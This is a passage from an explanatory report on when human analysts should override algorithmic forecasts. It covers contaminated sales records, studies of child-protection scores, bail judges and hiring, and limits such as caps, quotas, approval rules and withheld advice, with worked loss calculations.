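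## Whether analysts override the right cases

The calculations for caps, floors and averages assume an analyst of a given accuracy. But her estimates may contain the same error as the records, and she may change good forecasts while leaving bad ones unchanged. Studies of child protection, bail and sales forecasting give some idea of how often people override the right cases.

### Estimates learned from the same records

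Suppose an analyst's mean squared error, H, is 36 and the contaminated algorithm's, A, is 25. Under the averaging condition, how much her estimate can help depends on C, the average product of her errors and the algorithm's. If her errors average zero and are independent of the algorithm's, C is 0, and giving her estimate any positive weight below 0.82 (50/61) lowers expected loss. If she learned normal sales levels from the same inflated reports, so that her estimates are also 5 units too high on average, C is 25, and no weight on her estimate lowers expected loss.

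| Average error in her estimates | C | Weights that help | Loss at equal weights | Loss at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Below 0.82 | 15.3 | 14.8 |
| 2.5 units too high | 12.5 | Below 0.69 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| 5 units too high | 25 | None | 27.8 | 25.0 |

H is 36 in every row, so the chain couldn't tell these analysts apart by accuracy alone. If it compares their estimates with the contaminated records, which average 5 units too high, it will rank them in the wrong order. The analyst in the first row appears to have a mean squared error of 61, and the one in the last row only 11, if we ignore noise in the records. A chain that trusted whoever matched the records best would therefore choose the analyst in the last row, who can't help.

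In the running example, a cap based on inflated reports helps less but doesn't add to the loss. The inflated reports would lead the analyst to expect the best-selling product to sell 105 units a week instead of 100. If she sets the cap 5 units below that, at 100, she lowers expected loss by 0.8, compared with 1.7 for a cap of 95. If she sets it at 105, it never binds.

Chen and colleagues reason that heavier contamination makes it easier for a human bound to improve on the algorithm. This is true if the analyst's knowledge stays the same while the records get worse. If the growing excess also inflates her judgment, the upper bound she sets rises with the forecasts.

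People may also fail to notice how much their own information overlaps with the algorithm's. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information and ignored the correlation between the two. Agarwal and his co-authors concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

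In the running example, an analyst who wrongly assumes that C is 0 would give her own estimate a weight of 0.41. If she has absorbed half of the excess, the mistake raises the loss only from 20.7, the lowest possible, to 20.8. If she has absorbed all of it, the mistake raises the loss from 25 to 26.8.

Giving an analyst more data doesn't necessarily make her more independent of the algorithm. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, describes a study in which people made better adjustments when they had a database of past outcomes from similar circumstances. But if the chain built such a database from the faulty till's records, the analyst would learn the same error as the algorithm.

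### A faulty risk score in child protection

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to investigate calls about possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. One model estimates the risk that the child will be placed outside the home, and another estimates the risk of a further call about the child. Workers see the highest score that either model gives any child involved. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool flags the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker who wants to dismiss it needs a supervisor's approval.

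For some time, a fault in the live database queries returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs. The fault arose after the models had been trained, so it resembles a wrong visitor count on the day of a forecast. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown, and found that most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so.

The 2020 version of the study reported how often workers investigated different kinds of calls.

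| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was correct or too high | About 30% |
| All calls that the tool flagged as mandatory | 66% |
| Calls that the tool flagged by mistake | 57% |

Workers overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of mistaken ones. They were also far more likely to investigate a call with a middling score if the score should have been higher.

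They could do this without knowing about the fault. They had heard the call and could look up the family in the county's data system, which held the correct history even when the tool's inputs showed zeros. Their information didn't contain the score's error, whereas an analyst who learned from inflated sales reports would have the same bad information as the algorithm.

In a later, 2022 version, De-Arteaga and colleagues ran regressions on 23,626 calls from before and after the tool's introduction. They compared calls with the same correct score and adjusted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. If the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as for a correctly scored call, which would raise an even chance to 63%. The odds that these investigations ended with the county offering services or reopening an old case were also higher,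 by a factor of about 2.8.

Workers investigated mistakenly flagged calls more often than similar calls without a flag, and those investigations less often led to services or a reopened case. But only 41 calls were mistakenly flagged, and neither difference met the study's 1% threshold for statistical significance.

The 2020 version of the study compares mistaken flags with all flags, while the 2022 version compares them with similar calls that had no flag. Both results could be true if workers corrected only part of the error. The results could also be partly due to chance. The two samples differ slightly, but if the 2020 sample also contained about 41 mistaken flags, the 57% figure would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

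The errors in the scores weren't random, since De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict them from the characteristics of the case. Calls with scores that were too low may therefore have been riskier than other calls with the same correct score. The study shows that workers responded to information outside the score, but it can't show how much a wrong score would have affected their decisions on two otherwise identical calls.

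It also can't show whether the overrides lowered expected loss. The "correct" score is the tool's estimate with the right inputs, and it may still be wrong about the child. The county learned whether a family needed services only if a worker investigated, so nobody knows how many calls were wrongly dismissed. Even for investigated calls, the recorded outcome is a decision by county staff, which is an imperfect measure of harm to the child.

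De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did well. Besides having the original data, many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who had always worked with a score might do worse. The tool displayed only the score. Displaying its inputs as well might have exposed the fault, or it might have discouraged workers from checking the original data. A retrospective study can't test these explanations.

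The workers corrected low scores more reliably than high ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a 2012 study by Bushway and co-authors that found the opposite pattern among Maryland judges. When clerical errors made the recommended sentence for a violent offence too low, judges became more lenient, but they tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations. A retail chain therefore can't assume that analysts who catch underestimates will also catch overestimates.

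### Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm

Evidence from bail decisions is much less favourable to overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The data are pretrial decisions by judges in a US city from October 2016 onwards, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

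As in child protection, some outcomes are missing. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have committed misconduct if released. Angelova and her co-authors developed quasi-experimental methods to measure accuracy despite this gap, so their study addresses the question the hotline study does not answer.

The better judges were more likely to use relevant private information, meaning facts about a case that the algorithm doesn't have, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. In the retail example, an analyst would be using private information if she lowered a forecast because she knew the road outside the store would be closed. An analyst who overreacts might raise every forecast after one embarrassing stock-out.

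The bail study measures judges' discretion in general, not their response to a known fault in the algorithm's data. The same human judgment can improve on a poor algorithm and still do worse than a good one. For yes-or-no decisions, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) distinguishes corrective overriding, which rejects wrong advice, from detrimental overriding, which rejects correct advice. If all mistakes are equally harmful, overrides help when the corrective ones outnumber the detrimental ones.

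Suppose an analyst has to predict whether each of 100 products will sell out. She overrides half of the algorithm's wrong recommendations and a tenth of its correct ones.

| Correct recommendations | Corrective overrides | Detrimental overrides | Correct decisions after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | 9 | 86 |
| 70 | 15 | 7 | 78 |

The analyst is equally good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones in both rows. She makes the good algorithm's decisions worse because it makes so few errors that she wrongly overrides more correct recommendations than she fixes wrong ones. When the algorithm is right five times in six, she corrects as many decisions as she spoils.

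Contamination can therefore make an analyst's overrides helpful when they would otherwise do harm, but she needs some ability to pick out errors. If she overrides at random, she improves yes-or-no decisions only when the algorithm is wrong more than half the time. The judges whose overrides were no better than random would therefore be unlikely to improve decisions when the data fault is moderate.

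The average effect of overrides can also hide differences between kinds of cases. As evidence, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a field experiment with merchants in the car industry. They also cite research in which store managers improved on an automated ordering system by considering in-store handling costs, which the system ignored. A reviewer who considered only sales could mistake such an override for a forecasting error.

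### Following the algorithm too readily

Over-reliance means following a recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. It can lead to an error of omission, when someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm, or an error of commission, when someone acts on a wrong recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure may worsen over-reliance. They also cite findings that people rely less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake.

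An analyst rarely gets such a clear warning that a sales forecast is contaminated. Even with correct sales figures, it would take about 16 weeks for the average gap between forecast and sales to reach two standard errors. If her figures come from the faulty till, they will match the forecast on average, so she will never see the gap.

People may also follow a recommendation because overriding it could have bad consequences for them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For instance, a judge may worry less about criticism for releasing someone if the algorithm also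 recommended release.

Workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to override a flag, which is another burden of this kind. The requirement applied to correct and mistaken flags alike, and the signs of over-reliance in the 2022 analysis came mainly from the mistaken ones. Better information about errors wouldn't remove this burden, because a worker can suspect that a flag is wrong and still not think it worth asking a supervisor.

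Good algorithms may encourage over-reliance more than poor ones. In Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less reason to pay attention as an algorithm improves, so a better algorithm can lead to worse joint decisions. He tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. Recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none, according to Ethan Mollick's summary, quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*.

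This could matter for a retail chain as its contaminated records accumulate. The forecasts would become steadier, giving an analyst good reason to trust them more, but only outside knowledge can correct the error that remains.

Some people have a reason to follow biased advice even if they recognise the bias. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants in groups of three each choose how much to produce, from 0 to 100 units, and the price falls as total production rises. In equilibrium, each produces 24.75 units, and nobody can gain by changing only their own quantity. One version of the algorithm gives advice in line with this equilibrium. Another is biased towards 16.5 units each, which would raise all three participants' profits at consumers' expense.

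If the price falls linearly with output and each unit costs the same to produce, each participant earns a third more when all three follow the biased advice than in equilibrium. But one participant can earn another third by producing 33 units while the other two follow the advice. Someone who overrides the advice may therefore be taking advantage of the others rather than correcting a bias. In retail, too, a store manager who wants larger deliveries has little reason to lower a forecast that is too high.

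### Adjusting every forecast in the same way

An analyst with useful knowledge may still apply it to the wrong products. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong describe how people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using roughly the same weights every time, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. They call this naive advice weighting. People who do this stay too close to the algorithm when their private information is valuable and move too far from it when they have none.

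The harm is clearest when the bad records are concentrated in some products. Suppose again that the forecasts are 25 units too high for one fifth of the chain's products and correct for the rest. For every product, the errors in the analyst's own estimates average zero and have a standard deviation of 8 units.

| Weight on the analyst's estimate | Loss, affected products | Loss, other products | Average loss |
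|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 625 | 0 | 125 |
| 0.66 everywhere | 100 | 28 | 42 |
| 0.91 for affected products, 0 for the rest | 58 | 0 | 12 |

If the analyst must use the same weight for every product, the best weight is 0.66. It removes two thirds of the loss, so someone reviewing only the average would judge her overrides a success. But it is too low for the affected products and too high for the others. If she knew which products were affected and varied the weight accordingly, the loss would be less than a third as large.

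In the first experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Naive advice weighting increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, participants who could see which features the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, were better at deciding when to depart from it, and their error was 25% lower.

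In a third experiment, an intervention encouraged participants to stop averaging and to change the algorithm's prediction based only on their private information. The intervention reduced the error by 34%. In the retail example, an analyst who knows that certain tills add about 25 units to the forecasts would subtract 25 from the affected forecasts and leave the others alone. She wouldn't need to estimate total sales herself.

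This advice is harder to follow with contaminated data. In the experiments, the algorithm lacked information, and a list of its features helps people see what is missing. A list that includes "past sales" looks complete even when the past sales are wrong. The analyst would also need to know where the sales figures came from.

People also adjust forecasts when they have no private information. *Forecasting* reports that people tend to see patterns in random movements and change forecasts to match them. If an analyst moves each forecast halfway towards last week's sales, for example, the expected loss rises from 25 to 31 when the sales figures are correct. With figures from the faulty till, the loss rises to 106, because the adjustment leaves the 5-unit excess in place and adds a quarter of the variance of one record.

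### Warnings about unusual cases

An algorithm is often less reliable for outliers, which are cases unlike those in its training data. *Warnings and Endorsements* examines whether people make larger adjustments to an algorithm's predictions for outliers than for ordinary cases, called inliers. In the first experiment, participants who saw both kinds didn't vary their adjustments enough between the two. Their predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only outliers or only inliers.

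In a second experiment, some participants saw a warning when a case had unusual feature values, and others saw an endorsement when the values were ordinary. The warning reduced the distance from the best prediction by 35% on average, the endorsement by 28%, and both together by 49%. If the first experiment's participants had improved by the same 49%, they would still have been about 24% to 41% further off than people who saw only one kind of case. In a third experiment, the messages also worked for cases only slightly outside the range of the training data.

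The messages helped because the feature values showed where the algorithm was likely to err. For the retail chain, a warning would flag a visitor count of 2,000 at a store that never gets more than 1,000. It would miss the double-counted sales, because the affected products have ordinary prices, seasons and visitor numbers. An endorsement could do harm here, because it would mean only that the inputs look normal, and the analyst might think the forecast is right when it is 5 units too high.

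Another approach is to show where different sources disagree. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes an experiment with 240 participants in four groups of 60. Some saw only the AI's combined advice, while others also saw the separate advice from each type of input, including cases where the inputs led to different answers. Half of the groups also received explanations. The chain could similarly show separate forecasts based on till records and deliveries. For the product with x* = 60, the till forecast would be about 65, and the delivery forecast would be about 60 if deliveries matched true sales. A gap for one product could be chance, but if the till forecasts were about 5 units higher for nearly every product, that would suggest a fault in one of the sources.

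## Limits that keep overrides beneficial

Analysts with useful knowledge can still do harm if they change too many forecasts, or change them too far. The table lists five kinds of limit that can reduce that harm without banning overrides. In the last column, q is the share of overrides that move the forecast in the right direction.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs | Condition it helps to meet |
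|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds fixed before anyone sees the recommendation | Choosing a bound to get a preferred number | Anything the analyst learns later | Bound and recommendation are independent |
| Maximum distance from the recommendation | Large changes in the wrong direction | Large corrections | The change is below 2δ(2q − 1) |
| Quota of overrides | Routine changes to every forecast | Corrections when a fault is widespread | Overrides help on average where they occur |
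| Approval by a second person | Changes that one person can't justify | Time, and good changes nobody proposes | q is high |
| Overrides only in flagged cases | Changes to good forecasts | Errors that trigger no flag | The analyst is more accurate than the algorithm in those cases |

### Bounds fixed in advance

When forecasts depend on inputs such as price or weather, Chen and colleagues let the analyst set her bounds after she receives the recommendation. Their exact formula for the benefit still holds, but the simpler tests require the bound and the recommendation to be independent for a given x*, which is unlikely once she has seen the recommendation. She can also use a late cap to replace the recommendation with her own number. If the algorithm recommends 65 and she wants 48, she only has to set a cap of 48.

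The analyst can commit beforehand to a rule for calculating the limit instead of a fixed number. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, software recommends a fuel price of $5.10 a gallon, and the manager caps it at $5.00 because a nearby station charges $4.80. If she had committed beforehand to charging at most 20 cents more than that station, the cap would have been the same, and a reviewer would know that she hadn't picked it to suit the recommendation.

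Price tests can also provide bounds. Suppose a shop has tried prices from $1 to $10 on a product that costs it $1, and $5 earned the most. The manager then requires a price between the neighbouring test prices, $4 and $6. Chen and colleagues show that this can't lower profit if the range contains the best price and profit has a single peak.

In their illustration, the best price is $4, which is within the range. But the algorithm wrongly fits a straight line to demand and recommends about $5.05, which is also within the range and so isn't corrected. The method works best with many trials at a few prices. With more prices and the same number of trials at each, the wrong price is more likely to look best by chance.

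Bounds fixed early can't account for later events. If the analyst sets her caps on Monday and the road outside the store closes on Tuesday, the caps will be too high.

### A maximum distance from the recommendation

A chain may prefer to let the analyst see the forecast but limit how far she can move it. Suppose the algorithm is off by δ and she moves each forecast by a fixed step D. If she goes the right way, the loss becomes (δ − D)², provided we count overshooting as an error too. If she goes the wrong way, it becomes (δ + D)². Weighting the two by q and 1 − q gives

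expected loss = δ² + D² − 2δD(2q − 1)

The step lowers expected loss when D is below 2δ(2q − 1), so no step helps if q is 0.5. The best step is half that limit. With δ = 5 and q = 0.7, the limit is 4 and the best step is 2, which cuts the loss per overridden case from 25 to 21. A step of 6 raises the loss to 37, even though 70% of the overrides go the right way.

| Share going the right way (q) | Limit, δ = 5 | Best step and loss, δ = 5 | Limit, δ = 20 | Best step and loss, δ = 20 |
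|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None (25) | 0 | None (400) |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 (24) | 8 | 4 (384) |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 (21) | 16 | 8 (336) |
| 0.9 | 8 | 4 (9) | 32 | 16 (144) |

If the contamination bias is four times as large, steps can be four times as long. If the chain isn't sure that the records are wrong, it should multiply the step by the probability that they are. If δ is equally likely to be 5 or zero, and q is still 0.7 when there is a bias, the limit falls from 4 to 2 and the best step from 2 to 1.

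In practice, analysts propose changes of different sizes, and a limit on the size of a change reduces only the large ones. Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are always 5 units too high. An analyst wants to replace every forecast with her own estimate, and her errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8.

| Maximum distance | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| No overrides | 25 |
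| 3 units | 18.8 |
| 5 units | 21.2 |
| 10 units | 37.1 |
| No limit | 64 |

With a limit of 3 units, someone whose unlimited overrides would have more than doubled the loss instead reduces it by a quarter. This is nearly as good as averaging her estimate with the forecast at the best possible weight, which gives a loss of 18.0. The best limit is again δ(2q − 1), but q is now the share of overrides shortened by the limit that go the right way, about 79%.

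If the algorithm turns out to be right, the same limit prevents the analyst from adding more than 9 to the loss of any forecast, whereas unrestricted replacement would add 64 on average.

A single limit for all products has the same weakness as a single cap. If the forecasts for a fifth of the products are 25 units too high, a limit of 3 units leaves those forecasts at least 22 units too high. The chain would have to allow larger adjustments for those products, so it would need to know which ones they are.

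A firm could also let the algorithm learn how much weight to give an analyst's changes. Chen and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and co-authors, who suggest feeding human adjustments into an algorithm that predicts how long surgery will take. This could backfire with contaminated sales records, because a correct reduction of 5 units would look like a mistake against the faulty till's records, and the algorithm would learn to ignore it.

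### Limiting the harm from wrong prior knowledge

Statisticians have long studied how much a person's expectations should influence an estimate. In *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, Hodges and Lehmann (1952) considered someone who has a guess, based on experience, about which true values are likely. That person can ignore the guess and choose the minimax method, which has the smallest worst-case expected loss, or trust the guess and choose the method that does best on average if the guess is right.

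In their compromise, the statistician first decides how much extra worst-case loss is acceptable. The statistician then picks the method that does best on average under the guess, among those that stay within that limit.

Efron and Morris proposed simple rules of this kind in 1971 for cases where both the data and the prior guess follow bell curves. The usual method, the Bayes rule, pulls the estimate towards the guess by a fixed proportion of the distance between them. It does badly if the true value is far from the guess, because the pull keeps growing with the distance. Their "limited translation" rule caps the pull at a set maximum.

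Suppose a new product has only four sales records, all correct. Their average has an expected loss of 25 from noise alone. From similar products, the analyst expects the correct forecast to be around 60, with a standard deviation of 5. Her information is then as precise as the records, so the Bayes rule puts the forecast halfway between their average and 60. The limited rule does the same but never moves the average by more than 5 units:

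- If the average is within 10 units of 60, move it halfway to 60.
- If it is further away, move it 5 units towards 60.

| Correct forecast | Loss, records only | Loss, Bayes rule | Loss, limited rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| 70 | 25 | 31.3 | 30.7 |
| 80 | 25 | 106 | 49 |
| 100 | 25 | 406 | 50 |

If the analyst's expectations are right, the limit raises expected loss across such products only slightly, from 12.5 to 13.2. If they are badly wrong, the loss never exceeds 50 (25 from noise plus the square of the 5-unit limit), whereas the loss under the Bayes rule has no upper bound.

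Efron and Morris's limited rule only approximates the rule that Hodges and Lehmann's criterion requires. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, explain that the criterion is equivalent to mixing the guess with a second distribution, chosen to be as unhelpful as possible. The limited rule solves an easier version of that problem, one based on Huber's work on contamination. The exact rule is smoother near the guess and oscillates around the limited rule further out. Koenker and Gu quote an earlier complaint that the exact rule is very difficult to find and messy to use, but they found it quite tractable with modern optimisation software.

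A limit can also be unnecessary. Koenker and Gu describe a case in which the true value must lie between −1 and 1, the noise has a variance of 1, and the guess puts half the probability on each end. The Bayes rule without a limit has the smallest possible worst-case loss, about 0.45, and adding a Huber-type limit raises the loss above 0.62. An analyst who knows for certain that a product's sales stay within a narrow range therefore has less need for a distance limit, because that range already excludes extreme cases.

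The criterion has uses beyond forecasting. *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation* (2022) adapts Hodges and Lehmann's theorem to statistical tests that use historical information, where the harm to limit is a higher rate of false positives.

These guarantees protect against wrong beliefs, but they assume that the data are sound. When the records are contaminated, a tight limit can also prevent the analyst from fully correcting the error. If δ is 20 and she can move each forecast by only 5 units, the loss is at least 225 even if she always adjusts in the right direction. A chain should keep the limit tight if it trusts its records and loosen it if it suspects a large fault.

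### Quotas and flags

A quota limits how many forecasts the analyst may change, and a flag limits which ones. Both matter most when the errors are concentrated. The next table uses the earlier example of the chain whose forecasts are 25 units too high for one fifth of its products and correct for the rest. When the analyst overrides a forecast, she uses her own estimate, whose errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 8 units.

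| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| No overrides | 125 |
| She replaces every forecast | 64 |
| Quota of one fifth, and she picks the affected products | 12.8 |
| Quota of one tenth, and she picks affected products | 68.9 |
| Quota of one fifth, and she picks at random | 112.8 |
| Flag on 90% of affected products and 10% of the others | 29.1 |
| Flag on 10% of all products, unrelated to the fault | 118.9 |

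A quota of the right size works very well if the analyst can find the affected products. If she can't, it prevents most of the corrections, and the chain would do better to let her replace every forecast. A quota of one tenth is too small even for an analyst who chooses perfectly, because it leaves half of the affected products with bad forecasts.

The quota is more useful when the errors are small and widespread. If every forecast is 5 units too high, replacing all of them raises the loss from 25 to 64. A quota of one fifth limits the loss to 32.8, whichever products she picks.

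With flags, the analyst doesn't have to find the fault, but some other check must. A mismatch between till records and deliveries could reveal it, but a warning about unusual inputs would not.

The length of a product's sales history might also be a useful flag. Chen and colleagues cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants' changes to an automated system's advice reduced profitability overall but improved it for growth-stage products, which had limited historical data. A firm that finds the same pattern could allow overrides for such products and restrict them elsewhere. However, this flag identifies products with too few records for the algorithm, and contamination can be just as bad in products with long histories.

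### Approval by a second person

An approver can improve overrides by rejecting more of the wrong ones than the right ones. Suppose 100 forecasts are each 5 units off, and an analyst proposes to move each one by 2 units. Of these proposals, 70 go the right way. Each right change lowers the squared-error loss by 16, from 25 to 9, and each wrong one raises it by 24, from 25 to 49.

| Approver | Right changes made | Wrong changes made | Total reduction in loss |
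|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 70 | 30 | 400 |
| Approves 80% of right changes and 40% of wrong ones | 56 | 12 | 608 |
| Approves 40% of right changes and 80% of wrong ones | 28 | 24 | −128 |

The approver in the last row could be a conscientious person who checks proposals against the contaminated records. He would reject correct reductions because they conflict with those records. A second opinion adds little unless it comes from someone with different information.

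Approval also discourages people from proposing changes. If the analyst in the second row stopped proposing half of her changes to avoid the paperwork, regardless of which were right, the benefit would fall from 608 to 304, and the chain would do better with no approver.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this kind of discouragement. A person chooses between a safe and a risky action after an algorithm recommends one of them. A mistake is worse for the person if it goes against the recommendation, for instance because it triggers an audit or a backlash. The person then follows the recommendation too closely and makes less use of what they know.

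Suppose an unnecessary medical test does 1 unit of harm to the patient and the hospital, and a missed illness does 4. A doctor should order the test when the chance of illness is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If she also faces a penalty from the hospital, equivalent to 5 units, for missing an illness after the algorithm recommended a test, her threshold after that recommendation falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. She now tests a patient whose risk she puts at 15%, taking the recommendation into account. The expected harm to the patient and the hospital is 0.85 with the test, compared with 0.60 without the test.

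Allegheny County's approval rule for dismissing flagged calls could have the same effect. Asking workers for a reason whether they follow or override the algorithm would spread the burden more evenly, but it would take more time.

### When the analyst wants a different number

A store manager may want a forecast that is too high, because it brings larger deliveries. The delegation problem in economics is how much freedom an organisation should give such a person, who knows more than it does but has different aims. Bengt Holmström began the formal study of this problem in the 1970s. In the basic model, the organisation can't pay for accuracy and can only decide which numbers the person may choose.

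Suppose correct forecasts are again spread evenly from 0 to 100. A manager knows the correct forecast for every product but always prefers a number 10 units higher. If the chain lets him choose freely, the loss is 100.

Banning numbers in the middle makes the manager's choices worse. If he can't choose anything between 40 and 60, he picks whichever of the two is nearer when his preferred number falls between them. Those choices are still 10 units too high on average, but the error now varies from one choice to the next, which raises their loss from 100 to 133.

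A cap of 90 lowers the manager's choices where they would be highest and reduces the loss to 86.7. Under these assumptions, no other set of permitted numbers does better than a range with its top at 90. The manager may choose any number in that range because the cap reduces his bias, while gaps would add scatter without reducing it further.

The calculation is the same as for a cap on a contaminated algorithm. The best cap is the same whether a biased manager or a faulty till adds the 10 units.

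But the manager's forecasts must also be better than the algorithm's. If the algorithm's forecasts are 5 units too high, its loss is only 25, and the chain should keep them. If they are 20 units too high, its loss is 400, and even a manager with a known bias of 10 units does much better, with a loss of 100.

Knowing the direction of his bias also helps the chain choose a limit. The chain could let him lower forecasts freely but raise them only with approval. He has no selfish reason to lower a forecast, so when he does, he probably has information that the algorithm lacks.

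Alex Frankel's *Selecting Applicants* (2021) studies a hiring manager who interviews applicants and may overrule their test scores. The firm can't tell whether an exception reflects something the manager learned in the interview or a personal preference. Frankel finds that the firm's best policy can be as simple as letting the manager hire any group of applicants whose average test score is high enough. The manager can hire a low scorer he believes in, but he also has to hire enough higher scorers to keep the average up.

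The chain could copy this rule by requiring the manager's increases and reductions to cancel out across products. In the case where one fifth of the forecasts are 25 units too high, the informed manager would set every forecast 5 units too high. The loss would fall from 125 to 25, but only to 100 if he could choose freely. The rule stops him from inflating the total, but it also prevents him from removing the average excess caused by contamination.

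In hiring, a hard limit on overrides may also raise a legal problem. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that people who oversee a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. A limit that left them no way to reject a score would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

### Recommendations for people who may override them

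All these limits restrict what people do with the algorithm's recommendation. An organisation can also change what the algorithm recommends, or have it recommend nothing in some cases.

McLaughlin and Spiess propose withholding some advice from people who follow it too closely. In their simplest example, the person and the algorithm each see one number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The next table shows a version in which both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The algorithm either recommends the safe action when its number is in the upper half of the range and the risky action when it is in the lower half, or it withholds advice when its number is in the middle third.

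| Advice | Mistakes, no penalty for departing | Mistakes, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| Safe or risky | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| Safe, risky or "don't know" | 8.3% | 9.7% |

The penalty triples the person's loss from a mistake that goes against the advice. Adding "don't know" helps with or without the penalty, because the person learns that the algorithm's number is in the middle. It helps more with the penalty, because people then use their own information freely when the algorithm is least certain.

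Poor combined decisions are common. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review that found 53 articles comparing people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16.

In one experiment, 1,083 people each decided whether to hire 25 hypothetical applicants. Participants knew the role each applicant wanted, and the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of those in sales and 40% in communications. Someone who made the best use of either the role or the personality type alone would be right 76% of the time.

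McLaughlin and Spiess randomly assigned participants to one of five groups.

| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Departed from advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Best decision given personality type | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| The same, but withheld for types B and C | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Best decision for sales and communications applicants | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| The same, but withheld for types B and C | 80.1% | 28.2% |

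The algorithm in the fourth row differed from the one in the second only in its advice on type E. At least half of all type E applicants were good, but that was because of the engineers among them. Participants could recognise a good engineer without help, so the better algorithm recommended against hiring type E and left participants to override it for engineers, which they often did.

The group with the most accurate recommendations overrode them least and made the most mistakes of any group that received advice. A 20% limit on overrides would have made little difference to that group, but it would have restricted the others, who did better partly because they overrode the advice more often. A firm that changes its recommendations may therefore have to change its limits too.

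In theory, the algorithm in the last row should have produced the best results, because a perfectly rational participant would have made only one mistake in 25 with it. But the difference between the last two rows was too small to distinguish from chance. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that people do worse with overly complex recommendations. Of the 961 people who received recommendations, 376 gave a wrong answer to at least one question about how their algorithm worked, and the results were clearer among the rest. Participants also had a chart showing exactly how role and personality type determined quality, which no real recruiter has.

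McLaughlin and Spiess derive a more cautious rule for a designer who doesn't know what information people have. It uses records of people's unassisted decisions and the true quality of each applicant. The algorithm recommends hiring a personality type if the applicants of that type whom people rejected would, on average, have been worth hiring. It recommends against hiring the type if the applicants people hired were, on average, not worth hiring. Otherwise it gives no advice. This rule has the best guaranteed result if people are at least as likely to follow advice when their own decision would have been wrong as when it would have been right.

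The guarantee can exclude the most effective advice. Without advice, participants hired 67% of type E applicants. Of those they hired, 36% were bad, and of those they rejected, 53% were good. On these figures, the cautious rule recommends hiring type E applicants, even though advising against hiring them worked best. It would recommend against hiring them only if the designer assumed that people were more than about four times as likely to follow advice when they would otherwise have been wrong as when they would have been right.

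The rule also needs accurate records of which decisions were right. If a chain applied a similar method to the faulty till's records, the method would recommend raising accurate forecasts by 5 units.

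## Checking that overrides help

To judge its overrides, a chain needs three numbers for each forecast: the algorithm's recommendation, the analyst's final figure, and the store's actual sales. It should save the first two before the sales figure arrives, even when the analyst leaves the recommendation unchanged.

### Comparing the two forecasts

Call the recommendation a, the final forecast d and the week's sales y. Then

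benefit of overrides = average of [ (a − y)² − (d − y)² ]

The difference is zero wherever the analyst accepted the recommendation, so only the overridden forecasts contribute. Ordinary noise cancels out on average.

Because sales are noisy, a single week is still weak evidence of whether an override helped. Suppose the analyst correctly changes a forecast from 65 to 60. The algorithm's forecast is closer whenever sales exceed 62.5, which happens in four weeks out of ten. The benefit averages 25 with a standard deviation of 100, so the chain needs about 64 such overrides before the average is two standard errors above zero.

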